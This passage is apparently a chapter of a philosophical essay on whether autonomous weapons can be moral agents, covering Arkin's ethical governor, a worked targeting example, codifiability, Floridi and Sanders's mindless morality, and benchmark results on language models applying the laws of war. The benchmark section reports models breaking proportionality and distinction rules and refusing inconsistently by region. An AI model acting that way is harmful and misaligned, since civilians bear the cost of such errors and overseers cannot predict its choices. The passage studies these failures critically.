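Perfect obedience to the laws of war would be at most part of being moral. Those laws bind both sides equally, whatever they are fighting for. A soldier in an army of conquest can respect every civilian and prisoner he meets and still help take a country from the people who live there. The law also permits some killings that a decent person might refuse to commit, such as shooting the half-dressed man whom Orwell spared.

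Morality may sometimes require breaking a rule, for example when a standing order forbids a patrol to leave its route and an injured child is lying fifty metres off it. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that understanding what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it. Some laws include their own exceptions, but he doubts that there is always a further law covering when disobedience is right.

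A defender of the definition can answer that "the right rules" need not mean the law. Designers could add a rule against killing lawful targets who pose no danger, and another that lets the patrol leave its route to save a life. But they would then have to decide which rules to add, and the definition doesn't help with that because it covers only what a moral agent does once the right rules have been found.

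### The ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build a rule-following weapon came from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose "guilt" mechanism was part of the same project. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a program that stands between a robot's decision to attack and its weapons. They took the name from the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The rest of the robot can propose whatever it likes, and the governor blocks any attack that fails its checks:

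1. **The proposed attack.** The robot's control system proposes to attack a target. The governor considers the proposal only if people have authorised lethal force, the attack is militarily necessary and someone has accepted responsibility for it.
2. **Identification.** The sensors classify the target, for instance as a combatant, and attach a degree of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it can move to get a better look.
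3. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares the proposal with a list of forbidden acts, and a single match stops the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the program reclassifies him as a non-combatant and tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.
4. **Obligation.** At least one rule must positively require the attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged." Without one, the robot doesn't fire.
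5. **Weapon and position.** The governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected carnage. If that is still too much for a target of this importance, it tries a less effective weapon.
6. **Permission.** If some combination passes, the robot may fire. If none does, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason.

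Each prohibition is a short logical formula. For example, the one that protects cultural property applies if the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The robot stores prohibitions from the laws of war in its long-term memory, and two people must approve any change to them. It stores the rules for a particular mission in a separate short-term memory.

Importance runs from 1 to 5. The robot may cause no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. Arkin and his colleagues call these values purely hypothetical.

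Requiring an obligation makes the governor more cautious than the law. A soldier may usually attack a lawful target even without orders, but the governor fires only if a rule requires the attack. The fifth step is less cautious than it first appears, because the search as published stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable, without checking whether a weaker weapon would harm fewer people.

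### The mortar crew, step by step

The riverbed example, with invented numbers, shows what difference this makes. The sensors classify the man at the mortar as a combatant with a certainty of 0.97, above the threshold of 0.90. His shells are landing on a village, and the mission rules require engaging mortars that fire on villages. The importance is 4.

The wounded man lies one metre upstream of the mortar tube, the man with raised hands stands six metres upstream, and the boy is nine metres downstream. The drone's warhead kills everyone within ten metres. The warhead must burst within six metres of the tube to be sure of stopping the mortar. Suppose the drone also carries a small charge that kills within two metres and stops the mortar six times out of ten.

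| Weapon and burst point | Who dies besides the man firing |
|---|---|
| Warhead, 3 metres upstream | The wounded man and the man with raised hands |
| Warhead, at the tube | The wounded man, the man with raised hands and the boy |
| Warhead, 5 metres downstream | The wounded man and the boy |
| Small charge, 1.5 metres downstream | Nobody |

Suppose the prohibitions forbid targeting a wounded or surrendered man, but count his death as carnage if he is merely nearby. The warhead then kills at least two protected people wherever it bursts. If two deaths count as a medium amount of harm, the governor accepts them at importance 4 and never tries the small charge. It also has no basis for choosing between the boy and the man who has surrendered. In a tie, the program keeps the position it tested first, because it replaces its current best position only when it finds one with less carnage.

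If the importance were 2, the governor would reject the warhead and use the small charge, and all three protected people would live. There is some sense in allowing the warhead, because it is more likely to save the village. But the rule of proportionality requires a judgment about whether a better chance of silencing the mortar is worth two lives, and whoever filled in the table made that judgment before anyone had seen the riverbed.

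A mistake in perception could also decide who dies, even if the program applies its rules correctly. Suppose the sensors misidentify the boy's can as ammunition, and the governor counts him as a combatant when it estimates the carnage. The downstream burst now seems to kill only one protected person, so the governor selects it and kills the boy. If the sensors instead fail to detect the raised hands, the governor selects the upstream burst and kills the man who surrendered.

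The wording of the prohibitions matters as much. A rule that no blast may reach a wounded or surrendered man would exclude every use of the warhead. Lawyers disagree about whether attackers must count wounded enemy soldiers when they weigh the incidental harm of an attack, so a programmer can't simply take the answer from the law.

The second, third and fourth steps therefore depend on perception and intelligence to establish who is a combatant, who has given up, and where the shells are landing. The importance rating, the table of acceptable harm and the scope of the prohibitions depend on contested moral and legal judgements. The remaining tasks are comparing numbers and searching through positions, which computers do well.

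### What Arkin's team tested

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype and ran it in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. They gave a simulated unmanned aircraft a control system that proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so that any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor stops the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. That is the right decision, but the rule only protects the place, so it would not have applied if the soldiers had held the funeral in an open field.

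In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a point from which to release a 500-pound bomb without damaging either building, though the bomb may kill the people in the taxi. No release point rules out civilian deaths, and the target is important enough that the rules allow a few. An absolute prohibition protects the hospital, but the governor only has to minimise harm to the people in the taxi.

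These simulations show that the program can apply the rules when it receives correct descriptions, but not that a robot could produce such descriptions on a real battlefield. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of their research, and had not yet settled how the robot would combine evidence from different sources. It isn't clear what the US Defense Department thought of the work. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that you hand in a project and "get little or no feedback", although officials kept talking to him.

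### Can moral judgement be written down?

Perhaps better sensors and a better table would solve these problems. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think not. Besides the argument about acting for the right reasons, their 2015 paper contains an objection about codifiability. Moral judgement is codifiable if someone could write it down as rules that give the right answer when applied without further judgement. The objection goes like this:

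1. Whoever decides whom to kill in war must exercise moral judgement.
2. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
3. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
4. Therefore no machine can exercise the moral judgement that war requires.

They support the third premise by citing a long line of philosophers. John McDowell argued in 1979 that mechanically applying any set of moral rules, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further, arguing that good moral judgement doesn't rely on general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in principles often think that people need judgement to apply them. For example, you can't tell from a rule to keep promises whether "I'll be there at six" still binds you after an earthquake.

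The riverbed example makes this plausible. The rule "Don't fire at anyone with raised hands" would protect a soldier who raises his hands to lift a shell into the tube. Adding "unless he is holding a shell" would allow fire at a soldier who is holding one up to show that he is about to throw it away. A programmer can keep adding exceptions, but each one comes from somebody's sense that the previous rule gave the wrong answer, and the rules were supposed to replace that sense.

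Purves and his colleagues defend the second premise in less detail because they think it's fairly obvious that computers follow instructions. They cite Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the unspoken know-how behind human decisions. They leave open whether moral judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and particular judgements to one another, but they doubt that a computer could have any of these.

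The argument uses "codifiable" in two senses. A trained neural network is a very long list of numbers and instructions for using them, so engineers could in principle print out everything that determines its choices. If that makes its judgement codifiable, the second premise is true. But McDowell denied only that anyone could state principles that a person could apply mechanically, and nobody can read such principles off a network's numbers. In his sense, a machine might judge well without its judgement being codifiable, so the second premise is false. To repair the argument, Purves and his colleagues would have to show that no computation could match good moral judgement, which is a much stronger claim than that morality has no complete set of rules.

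### Learning from examples

The obvious way to build a moral machine without giving it explicit rules is to train it on examples. MacIntosh suggests exposing robots to "our unsystematised moral reflexes" and letting them learn to copy us, much as people learn moral skills they can't put into words.

The examples used to train a machine already contain somebody's judgements. Suppose officers label 10,000 aerial images "attack" or "hold fire", and a drone learns from the labels. If the officers assumed that most people carrying cans near mortars were carrying ammunition, the drone will learn to shoot boys carrying water. If they disagreed about how many civilian deaths destroying a mortar would justify, it will learn a compromise that perhaps none of them held. The drone therefore acquires only a descriptive morality, that of the officers.

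The codifiability objection still fails despite this rejoinder, because recruits also learn from the examples and mistakes of their elders. But learning moves the hard choices from the programmer to whoever picks and labels the examples, and makes those choices harder to find afterwards. Anyone can read the governor's table and complain that it allows too much harm at level 4, but a trained network contains no such entry.

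Schieman worries that a machine trained only on examples of lawful conduct might learn the wrong rule. The law prohibits intentional attacks on civilians without exception, but the machine might learn not to attack civilians unless a great deal is at stake. Both rules lead to the same conduct in every ordinary case, so its trainers might not notice the difference until a high-stakes case arose. Schieman accepts that armies may care only whether a machine complies, not whether it follows rules in any stricter sense, and he has some sympathy with that view. But he doubts that a machine with no explicit representation of the law could extend it to new situations.

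That doubt applies less to current language models than to the systems Schieman mainly had in mind, which recognised patterns and coped badly with small changes of context. A language model has learned from examples, but an operator can also give it an explicit statement of the law, such as the text of a treaty, and it can quote the relevant article and argue about how it applies. This does not guarantee that the law governs what the model does, but researchers can test whether it does.

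### Why the laws of war are hard to follow

Schieman describes three difficulties a machine would have to overcome to follow a rule. People often think of this as the easy part of morality, he thinks, because they are good at it.

Rules differ in kind. A rule against attacking anything outside the mission area requires only a comparison of coordinates. The duty to treat the wounded humanely covers countless situations without listing them. Other rules permit an act without requiring it, as when the law allows an attack on a man firing a mortar. A drone that treated permissions as orders would kill every soldier it lawfully could, and one that could handle only rules about coordinates could not apply the duty to treat the wounded humanely.

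The meaning of a word also depends on the setting and the speaker. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths. Schieman observes that the whole effect of this rule depends on the word "reasonable", which can require a lot or very little, depending on the standards of the community using it. Suppose the boy will be out of danger in forty seconds, but in that time the mortar will fire four more shells at the village. The boy's father and a villager could speak the language perfectly and still disagree about whether it is reasonable to wait.

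Finally, rules have to work together. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In some campaigns against insurgents, orders have let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be helping the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A machine that followed only the order would fire at an improvised ambulance. If it also considered why the law protects ambulances, it might hold its fire, but it would then have to weigh that purpose against the order. Schieman also mentions a 1907 rule against killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers came to read as a ban on assassination, though nobody could work that out from the sentence alone.

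Noto La Diega describes a case in which perception and interpretation are hard to separate. A frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine may register only a person running towards two armed people. Some engineers would have the weapon treat everyone as a civilian whenever its classification was uncertain. Noto La Diega objects that this would make the weapon much less useful. He may well be right, but that is a reason for an army not to buy the weapon, not evidence that it would break the law. He has a better point about weapons intended only for empty places. A desert full of tanks may seem a safe place to use an autonomous weapon, but some of the soldiers there could be lost and wounded.

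Schieman doesn't think any of this is impossible for a machine, since human brains manage it. He calls it an empirical question, and researchers have begun to collect evidence.

### How language models apply the laws of war

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios and scored how well their decisions complied with the laws of war. Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, had the highest compliance score, 92.0%. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model that anyone can download, scored 79.0%. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that can run on a portable device, scored 31.0%. The performance of small models matters for weapons because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the computer it carries.

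Even the best score would be worrying in a weapon. If the weapon decided lawfully only as often as that score suggests, it would break the law about 80 times in 1,000 decisions like these. The rate in real operations could be much lower, because many cases would be easier than those in the test, but it could be higher if the model also had to work out the facts for itself.

Disproportionate force made up 38% of violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%, restricted weapons 11%, and other breaches 5%. The more advanced models sometimes misjudged proportionality when an attack had several competing objectives, whereas the small ones made basic mistakes. This is roughly what Schieman would expect, since proportionality depends most on vague words and on considering everything at once. The scoring has the same difficulty, though, because somebody had to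 decide which attacks were disproportionate, and competent lawyers might have judged a few close cases differently.

The models' refusals are harder to reconcile with rule-following. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of the time and Qwen3.5 2.9%. But no model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although those scenarios were just as violent and their humanitarian dilemmas just as difficult. The name of a region shouldn't affect whether a model will take part in an attack, any more than the colour of the boy's shirt should, so something other than the laws of war was influencing the models.

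*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) separates clear breaches from doubtful cases. It measures how often a model chooses to attack civilian targets, and treats any result above zero as a sign that the model violates distinction. It also measures how often the model attacks targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a power station that supplies a town and a barracks. Such an attack may be lawful, so a high figure shows that the model often makes decisions that need careful weighing, but doesn't prove that it broke the law. The paper compares both figures across models and regions. Keeping them separate is sensible because a single compliance score can hide the difference between a model that bombs a market and one that doesn't weigh an attack on a power station quite carefully enough.

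When a model is given a written description of a battle, the writer supplies the facts, just as the simulator supplied them to Arkin's governor. A good score is therefore evidence that the model applies the rules well, but not that a drone running it would recognize that the boy's can holds water.

### A question no program can always answer

Some critics claim to have a mathematical proof that machines cannot always do the right thing. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, base theirs on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case.

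The proof starts from the assumption that a program, called Oracle, always gives the right answer. A programmer could use it to build another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Oracle to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if Oracle's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore stops if Oracle's answer is that it won't, and runs forever if Oracle's answer is that it will stop. Oracle is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

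Englert and colleagues describe a moral problem in which an engineer with a criminal past delivers software to control a railway switch. A robot must release her if the software is harmless and detain her if it would ever send a train into a group of workers. The robot can read all of the code, and the code fully determines what the switch will do, so there is a right answer. Yet no program can find that answer for every piece of software the engineer might have written.

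The result holds even if she guarantees that her software always responds quickly, because she could hide another program inside it. Each time the switch receives a signal, the software runs the hidden program for as many steps as the signal has digits, and diverts the train only if the hidden program stops within that time. Every response is fast, but some signal will divert a train if and only if the hidden program would eventually stop, so determining whether such a signal exists is the halting problem again. In a military version, drones inspect the software of self-driving convoys and may use deadly force only if terrorists have tampered with it.

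The mathematics is correct, but it has little bearing on the riverbed. The theorem concerns a single method that must work for every possible program and every possible input. The drone has to judge one scene in a few seconds, with limited data. It can use a rule that always produces a decision in time, such as holding fire if it isn't certain after three seconds. That rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, but because of a blurred image or a bad estimate, not the halting problem. Even a question about software becomes answerable in principle if it has a time limit. One can find out whether a program will divert a train on a particular signal within the next thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps.

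Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the troublesome cases may be rare and artificial, and that a full treatment would have to consider average cases and time limits. They don't claim that people could do better. A human guard given the same code has no known method that works every time, and nobody would call her immoral for failing to find one. If morality requires only what an agent could know or do, the theorem doesn't show that a machine must sometimes act wrongly.

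The theorem matters more to weapons inspectors. No general-purpose checker could correctly determine, for every weapon's software, whether it would ever fire at a civilian. Englert and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to supply a mathematical proof that each program meets its specification. Such a proof may be hard to find, but a computer can check a finished one. The proof would guarantee only that the software does what the specification requires. If the specification forbids firing at civilians but the sensors label the boy a combatant, the software can meet the specification and still kill him. Englert and colleagues also worry that a government might one day misuse their theorem to excuse a war crime as a mathematically unavoidable error.

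### Law that already works like a machine

MacIntosh rejects the criticism that machines can't take part in law and morality because they only carry out rules. He argues that people spend much of their moral lives trying to do just that. A judge ought to give the same sentence before lunch as after it, and a soldier ought to spare prisoners however angry he is. Laws and principles are commitments that people make in advance so that their decisions won't depend on their mood, and a machine could keep such commitments better than its makers can.

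Institutions also divide the work. Legislators make laws, judges interpret them and police officers enforce them, and none of them has to master the whole of morality. Each level carries out decisions from above almost automatically. MacIntosh infers that a robot needs only enough moral competence to do its own job as well as the fallible people who do it now. He imagines a civil war in which the side we want to arm would probably use our weapons for revenge. Autonomous weapons we had programmed might win the war for that side without a massacre afterwards.

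MacIntosh knows that much of law isn't mechanical. On what he calls the rote conception, law consists of clear rules that officials apply literally, as they do with parking fines. On the deliberation conception, it is a continuing argument about ambiguous rules. He thinks people overestimate how hard even this second kind of law would be to automate. He imagines a machine that picks at random among the interpretations that the parties to a case propose, searches past judgments for statements that support its pick, and tries another interpretation if it finds none. Often more than one verdict is defensible, so a lawyer might find nothing wrong with the machine's decision. He concludes that machines can produce good enough law, "because good enough is all that law ever is."

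This is persuasive for a dispute about a fence, because the loser can appeal and a court can correct a bad decision years later. In the riverbed, the governor's tie between the boy and the man who surrendered is a real instance of MacIntosh's random choice, but neither the boy nor the man can appeal. MacIntosh's division of labour has a similar weakness. Police officers can report that a law is working badly, and soldiers can refuse a criminal order, so the people who carry out laws and orders can correct the mistakes of those who issue them. A machine that followed its orders more faithfully than any soldier would also follow mistaken orders more faithfully, unless its designers gave it some way to object.

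MacIntosh also admits that the lowest-ranking jobs may be the hardest to automate. Recognising a face in pain is harder for a computer than applying a tax code, so he expects a machine general to be easier to build than a machine soldier. His general, "WebGeneral", would authorise or forbid a mission based on officers' answers to questions about the risk to civilians and the importance of the target. It would still rely on the officers for these facts, as Arkin's governor relied on the simulator.

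MacIntosh also does not think that morality is only a matter of following rules. He would let a machine choose its own behaviour only if it could do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the situations it was meant for. It would also have to justify its choices, respond to objections and learn from its mistakes. The drone with fixed rules can do none of this, even if it always obeys them. MacIntosh even doubts that a machine could be a full moral agent unless it cared whether it achieved its goals. This brings back the requirement for feeling that the definition was meant to avoid.

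## Morality without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a definition under which something can be a moral agent without free will, feelings, desires or other mental states, and without being responsible for what it does. They called this "mind-less morality". An inspector could apply their definition to a drone using only what she can observe, but she first has to decide which features to observe, and that decision can change whether the drone counts as a moral agent.

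### Levels of abstraction

A level of abstraction is the set of observables someone uses to describe a system. An observable is a feature with a range of possible values, such as a car's speed or the number of people who have owned it. In one of Floridi's examples, three people discuss the same vehicle. A possible buyer mentions its anti-theft device and single owner, a hobby mechanic mentions the new paint and replacement engine, and an economist mentions the price of spare parts. All three can be right, although their levels share no observables.

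Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent also depends on the level. At a given level, an agent has to meet three conditions:

1. **Interactivity.** It responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
2. **Autonomy.** It can change its state without a stimulus.
3. **Adaptability.** It can change the rules by which its state changes, for instance by learning from what happens to it.

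This kind of autonomy is much weaker than Kant's, and weaker than the Pentagon's too. A kitchen timer has it while it counts down.

An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. The definition doesn't specify whether results or intentions make an action good. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) describes some of the cases Floridi uses. A stone meets none of the three conditions and a pendulum meets only one, autonomy, but a program that screens job applications meets all three and counts as a moral agent.

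Floridi's main argument for the definition is a thought experiment about a hospital camera that shows two agents responding to patients. Both make decisions without prompting and change their methods when a treatment fails. One kills a patient and the other cures one. Both appear to be moral agents, but one is a human and the other a machine. Floridi argues that if you can't tell which is which, you should accept that machines can be moral agents.

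### From matchboxes to drones

Floridi explains adaptability with a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If the machine loses, he removes the beads for the moves it made, and if it wins or draws, he adds more of them, so that after enough games it never loses.

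Someone who watches a single game sees the machine move but can't see it learn. Over a whole tournament, an observer sees it improve, so at that level it is adaptable and therefore an agent. But an observer who can also see inside the boxes and knows the instructions for the beads finds that the operator follows the same procedure after every game. The rules never change at this level, so Floridi concludes that the machine is not an agent.

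The weapons give similar results:

| | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable, judged by behaviour over many missions | Adaptable, judged with the program in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drone with fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Learning drone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it still learns | No |

The landmine changes its state only when someone steps on it. A mine with a timer that switched it off after a month would be autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, but it still wouldn't learn anything.

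The drone with fixed rules can look adaptable from outside. Suppose its programmers wrote a rule that it needs less certainty to attack after taking ground fire. A villager who saw only the attacks might think the drone had learned to be more aggressive, but a programmer would know it was applying the same rules as before. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* distinguishes a user's view of an agent from its designer's view, and argues that if a table nobody can modify controls the agent, it is not a moral agent from the designer's view. The designer is then fully responsible for what it does.

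The learning drone counts as an agent if it keeps learning in service and the observer sees only its behaviour. An engineer who could see its stored numbers and the procedure that updates them would be in the same position as someone looking into the matchboxes. If its makers stopped training it before delivery, even an outside observer might find no adaptability, unless revising an answer after an objection counts as changing a rule.

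The same reasoning could exclude the soldier. If a neuroscientist could follow every cell in the soldier's brain and knew the laws by which the cells change, his learning might look like a fixed procedure too. Floridi doesn't settle whether a person can be described this way. If so, people are agents only as long as nobody observes them in enough detail, which is hard to believe.

### A threshold for good and evil

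So far the definition only identifies moral agents. To judge them, Floridi and Sanders add a threshold on the observables. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if some action violates it. When the observables are numerical, a formula can combine their values into a single number, which must not exceed a limit people agreed on in advance.

Suppose a government tests two drones, and its only observable is the number of civilian deaths to expect from each strike. It sets the limit at 0.5, equivalent to an even chance of killing one civilian. Each drone carries out 200 strikes:

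- Drone A's strikes each have an expected toll of 0.4. It never exceeds the limit, so it is good. Its expected total is 200 × 0.4 = 80 deaths.
- Drone B has an expected toll of 0.01 in 199 strikes and 0.6 in one. That one strike makes it evil. Its expected total is (199 × 0.01) + 0.6 = 2.59 deaths.

The good drone can therefore be expected to kill about thirty times as many civilians as the evil one. The strict definition is equally odd when applied to people. A soldier who fires too early once in twenty years counts as evil, as does one who shoots prisoners every week, and hardly anyone who has seen much fighting would count as good.

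The best reply is to choose a different threshold. Floridi uses one himself for an email filter, which he would call good if it misfiled no more than a fixed percentage of messages. The government could likewise limit the average to 0.05 expected deaths per strike. Drone B then passes with an average of about 0.013, and Drone A fails. But a Drone C that carried out 199 strikes in empty desert and one strike on a crowded market with nine expected deaths would also pass, because its average is only 0.045. If the government also limits each strike to one expected death, only Drone B passes.

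These limits seem sensible only because they agree with what most people already think about the three drones. The definition doesn't supply them, and Floridi accepts that people have to use ethical judgement to set them. He could reply that he is defining what it is to meet a moral standard and leaving the standard itself to moral theory. That is reasonable, but then calling a drone "good" means very little until we know who set the limit. If a militia allowed 500 civilian deaths per strike, the definition would count its drones as morally good as long as they stayed within that limit.

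The choice of observables matters as much. If the drone in the riverbed never fires, it stays within every limit on deaths per strike while the mortar destroys the village. To count the villagers, the government would have to include deaths the drone could have prevented. It would also have to decide whose forecast to use, because a drone that always forecast zero deaths from its own strikes would pass every test based on its own forecasts.

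Condemning an agent for one violation is less strange for drones than for soldiers. One soldier's lapse is weak evidence about the rest of his company. But if a drone attacks a surrendering man because of a software fault, every drone with the same software has that fault, so one such attack would be a good reason to ground them all.

### Censure without blame

Floridi and Sanders separate being the source of good or evil from being responsible for it. Floridi calls the source "accountable", which is confusing because the word normally describes someone who has to answer for his conduct. His example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. Floridi thinks Oedipus was the source of a great evil but not responsible for it. Similarly, he considers search-and-rescue dogs moral agents because they save lives, but doesn't hold them responsible for the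 result because the search is only a game to them.

This lets people respond to a harmful system without first finding a culprit. Large teams write software using components that other people made, and the finished programs can interact in ways nobody foresaw. After a bad strike, an inquiry might take years to decide whether a programmer, a tester or a commander was at fault. Floridi proposes three degrees of censure for artificial agents, which he compares to what antivirus programs do to infected files. People can monitor and modify the system, disconnect it, or delete it without keeping a copy, but none of these measures is a punishment.

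But the comparison with the river weakens the case for calling the drone a moral agent. People raise riverbanks and armies withdraw faulty rifles without regarding the river or the rifles as moral agents. Floridi's remedies are useful, but nobody needs his definition to justify them. They also leave open whether anyone is to blame for a death when every person involved took proper care.

Kenneth Himma, whose definition of moral agency requires consciousness, rejects the separation. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* argues that anything subject to moral standards is responsible for its behaviour under them, and presents this as a comparatively uncontroversial claim about the concept. On Himma's account, a source of evil that can't be responsible isn't a moral agent.

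Floridi's best answer is that parents judge what small children do before the children are responsible for it. A mother tells a two-year-old that hitting is wrong without holding him responsible as she would an adult. But she does this partly because she expects him to become responsible one day, and nobody expects that of an email filter. Himma seems right about how people ordinarily use "moral agent". Floridi wants to change that use, so he has to show that the change is worth making.

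### Harm and wrong

Suppose two soldiers each shoot a man who has raised his hands to surrender. The first is terrified and fires before he notices the hands. The second sees the surrender and shoots anyway. A camera might record the same movement and the same death, but most people would call the first shooting a terrible mistake and the second a murder.

In their earlier paper *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders started from the traditional distinction between moral evil, such as torture, and natural evil, such as an earthquake. They thought software agents had produced a hybrid of the two. But a threshold on deaths measures only harm, which an earthquake can also cause. The three conditions rule out the earthquake, but they don't show that anyone who meets them and causes harm has done wrong.

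Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri argue that Floridi confuses behaviour with action. They think behaviour is action only if it can be explained by mental states such as beliefs, as when a man drinks a glass of milk because he believes it will quench his thirst. They deny that a system that merely processes data acts in this sense, however serious the consequences. Like Johnson, they think a moral agent needs mental states. By their account, Floridi answers that such states are desirable but unnecessary, and that nobody can reliably observe them in others. They reply that nobody directly feels another person's pain either, yet pain matters a great deal to morality.

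That reply is sound, and it also exposes a weakness in the hospital example. If a person and a machine are indistinguishable on camera, that may be because the footage leaves out what matters. A nurse who gives a patient poison by mistake would also be indistinguishable on camera from a poisoner.

Floridi can answer that the difference between the two soldiers affects only how responsible they are. A better answer is to observe more of their behavior. The terrified soldier would probably have held his fire if he had had another second to look, while the other would still have shot. Engineers could test a drone in a similar way by giving it clearer images of the same surrender. If it then holds its fire, it needs better sensors, and if it still attacks, the fault is in how it chooses targets. These tests would distinguish some mistakes from a settled disregard for surrender, which a count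 of deaths cannot do, but they wouldn't reveal whether the drone had a mind.

### Who picks out the relevant facts?

Bernd Stahl, a specialist in computing and social responsibility, makes a different objection in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004). He defines information as data with meaning, and argues that moral agents need information, whereas computers only process data. Stahl was answering an earlier paper by Floridi and Sanders, but his point also applies to the later definition.

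Stahl imagines pushing an old lady off the pavement into the street. To judge the push, you would need to know whether a reckless skater was about to hit her, whether she had asked for a push, or whether he wanted a lorry to run her over. Any situation contains endless facts, and Stahl thinks no algorithm can determine in advance which of them matter. People can because they share a life in which these facts have meaning. He also warns against calling something moral merely because its effects are good, since by that standard a working water tap would be moral.

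Stahl meant this as a claim about the computers of 2004, and he admitted he couldn't show that computers would never understand meaning. He doubted that one would soon discuss morality well enough for a questioner to mistake it for a person. Current language models make that doubt look dated. Many could identify the skater as relevant and the colour of the old lady's coat as irrelevant. Stahl might say they have only learned how people talk about such cases, since he thought understanding would probably require a body, emotions and a shared life. But then his example no longer shows something a computer can't do.

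The water tap isn't a counterexample to Floridi and Sanders, because a tap doesn't learn. They also don't require the agent to identify the relevant facts, because the people who choose the observables have already done so. This protects the definition from Stahl's objection, but it leaves an important part of moral judgment to people. If nobody lists raised hands as an observable, a drone can shoot every man who surrenders and still count as good under the definition, as long as it stays within the limit on civilian deaths. An agent that understood the situation would notice that the list was incomplete.

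### Does the description decide the answer?

Floridi thinks that when users can't see a program's code, the appropriate level of abstraction leaves the code out. Suppose two countries buy the same learning drone, and the manufacturer shows the code to only one of them. The drone would then be a moral agent in the country that can't see the code and a piece of equipment in the other, although it would behave identically in both.

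Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter in a volume about Floridi's philosophy, argues that there are no natural levels of abstraction and concludes that the level Floridi and Sanders chose for morality is "too artificial and too simple" to characterise it. In a related criticism, Johnson and Keith Miller argued in 2008 that morality already belongs to a particular level with its own concepts, so nobody may widen or narrow it simply by changing the level. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri endorse this criticism.

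Floridi can reply that a level doesn't have to be natural to suit a purpose better than another. A map of the underground isn't natural, but it is better than a satellite photograph for changing trains. He thinks people can rank levels by how informative they are, how well they fit the data and how much they explain, which answers the objection that any description is as good as another. But by those criteria, an inspector who wants to predict what a learning drone will do next should prefer the level that includes its program, and at that level the drone isn't an agent.

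Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also accuse Floridi of fallaciously concluding that something really is an agent because it counts as an agent at one level of description. They point out that describing a driverless car as a decision-maker doesn't make it conscious.

A defender could say that some real features appear only at certain levels. A gas really does have a temperature, although none of its molecules does. This is a good reply to the general objection, but it doesn't work for Floridi's example. Someone who tracked every molecule could still calculate the temperature, whereas someone who looks into the matchboxes is supposed to find that the machine isn't adaptable. Floridi could avoid the problem by saying that the machine learns at every level and that the boxes show how it learns. The learning drone would then still be an agent after its code was published, but he would have to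 give up his claim that agency disappears at the more detailed level.

### Morality or safety?

The threshold is more useful than the conditions for agency, because an inspector can apply it without deciding whether the drone is an agent. A government can publish the observables and the limits, say who chose them, and withdraw any weapon that exceeds the limits. This would be a usable standard of moral conformity if the limits were right and the tests included cases like the man with raised hands.

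It also closely resembles a safety standard. Regulators limit how much current may leak from a toaster, but people don't call a toaster immoral for exceeding the limit. Philip Brey (2014), a Dutch philosopher of technology, uses the more modest term "moral factors" for things that affect what is morally at stake without being moral agents. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri similarly distinguish a moral role from moral agency. In their examples, a seat-belt reminder and an algorithm that removes racial or religious discrimination from lending have moral roles but are not moral agents.

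In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) complains that people treat counterintuitive claims in ethics as silly or immoral, though they readily accept that whales aren't fish and that the earth spins at about 1,000 miles an hour. But people accept the earth's speed because astronomers can measure it, whereas no measurement shows that an email filter is a moral agent. The case for calling it one therefore depends on what this new usage helps people do.

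Calling the standard moral means more than calling it a safety standard. A drone that reliably killed every prisoner its owners wanted dead might be safe from their point of view, since it would never malfunction or hurt its operators. A moral standard also has to be defensible to the prisoners and the people in the village, and the people who set the limits would have to defend it.

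## Degrees of moral capacity and how to test them

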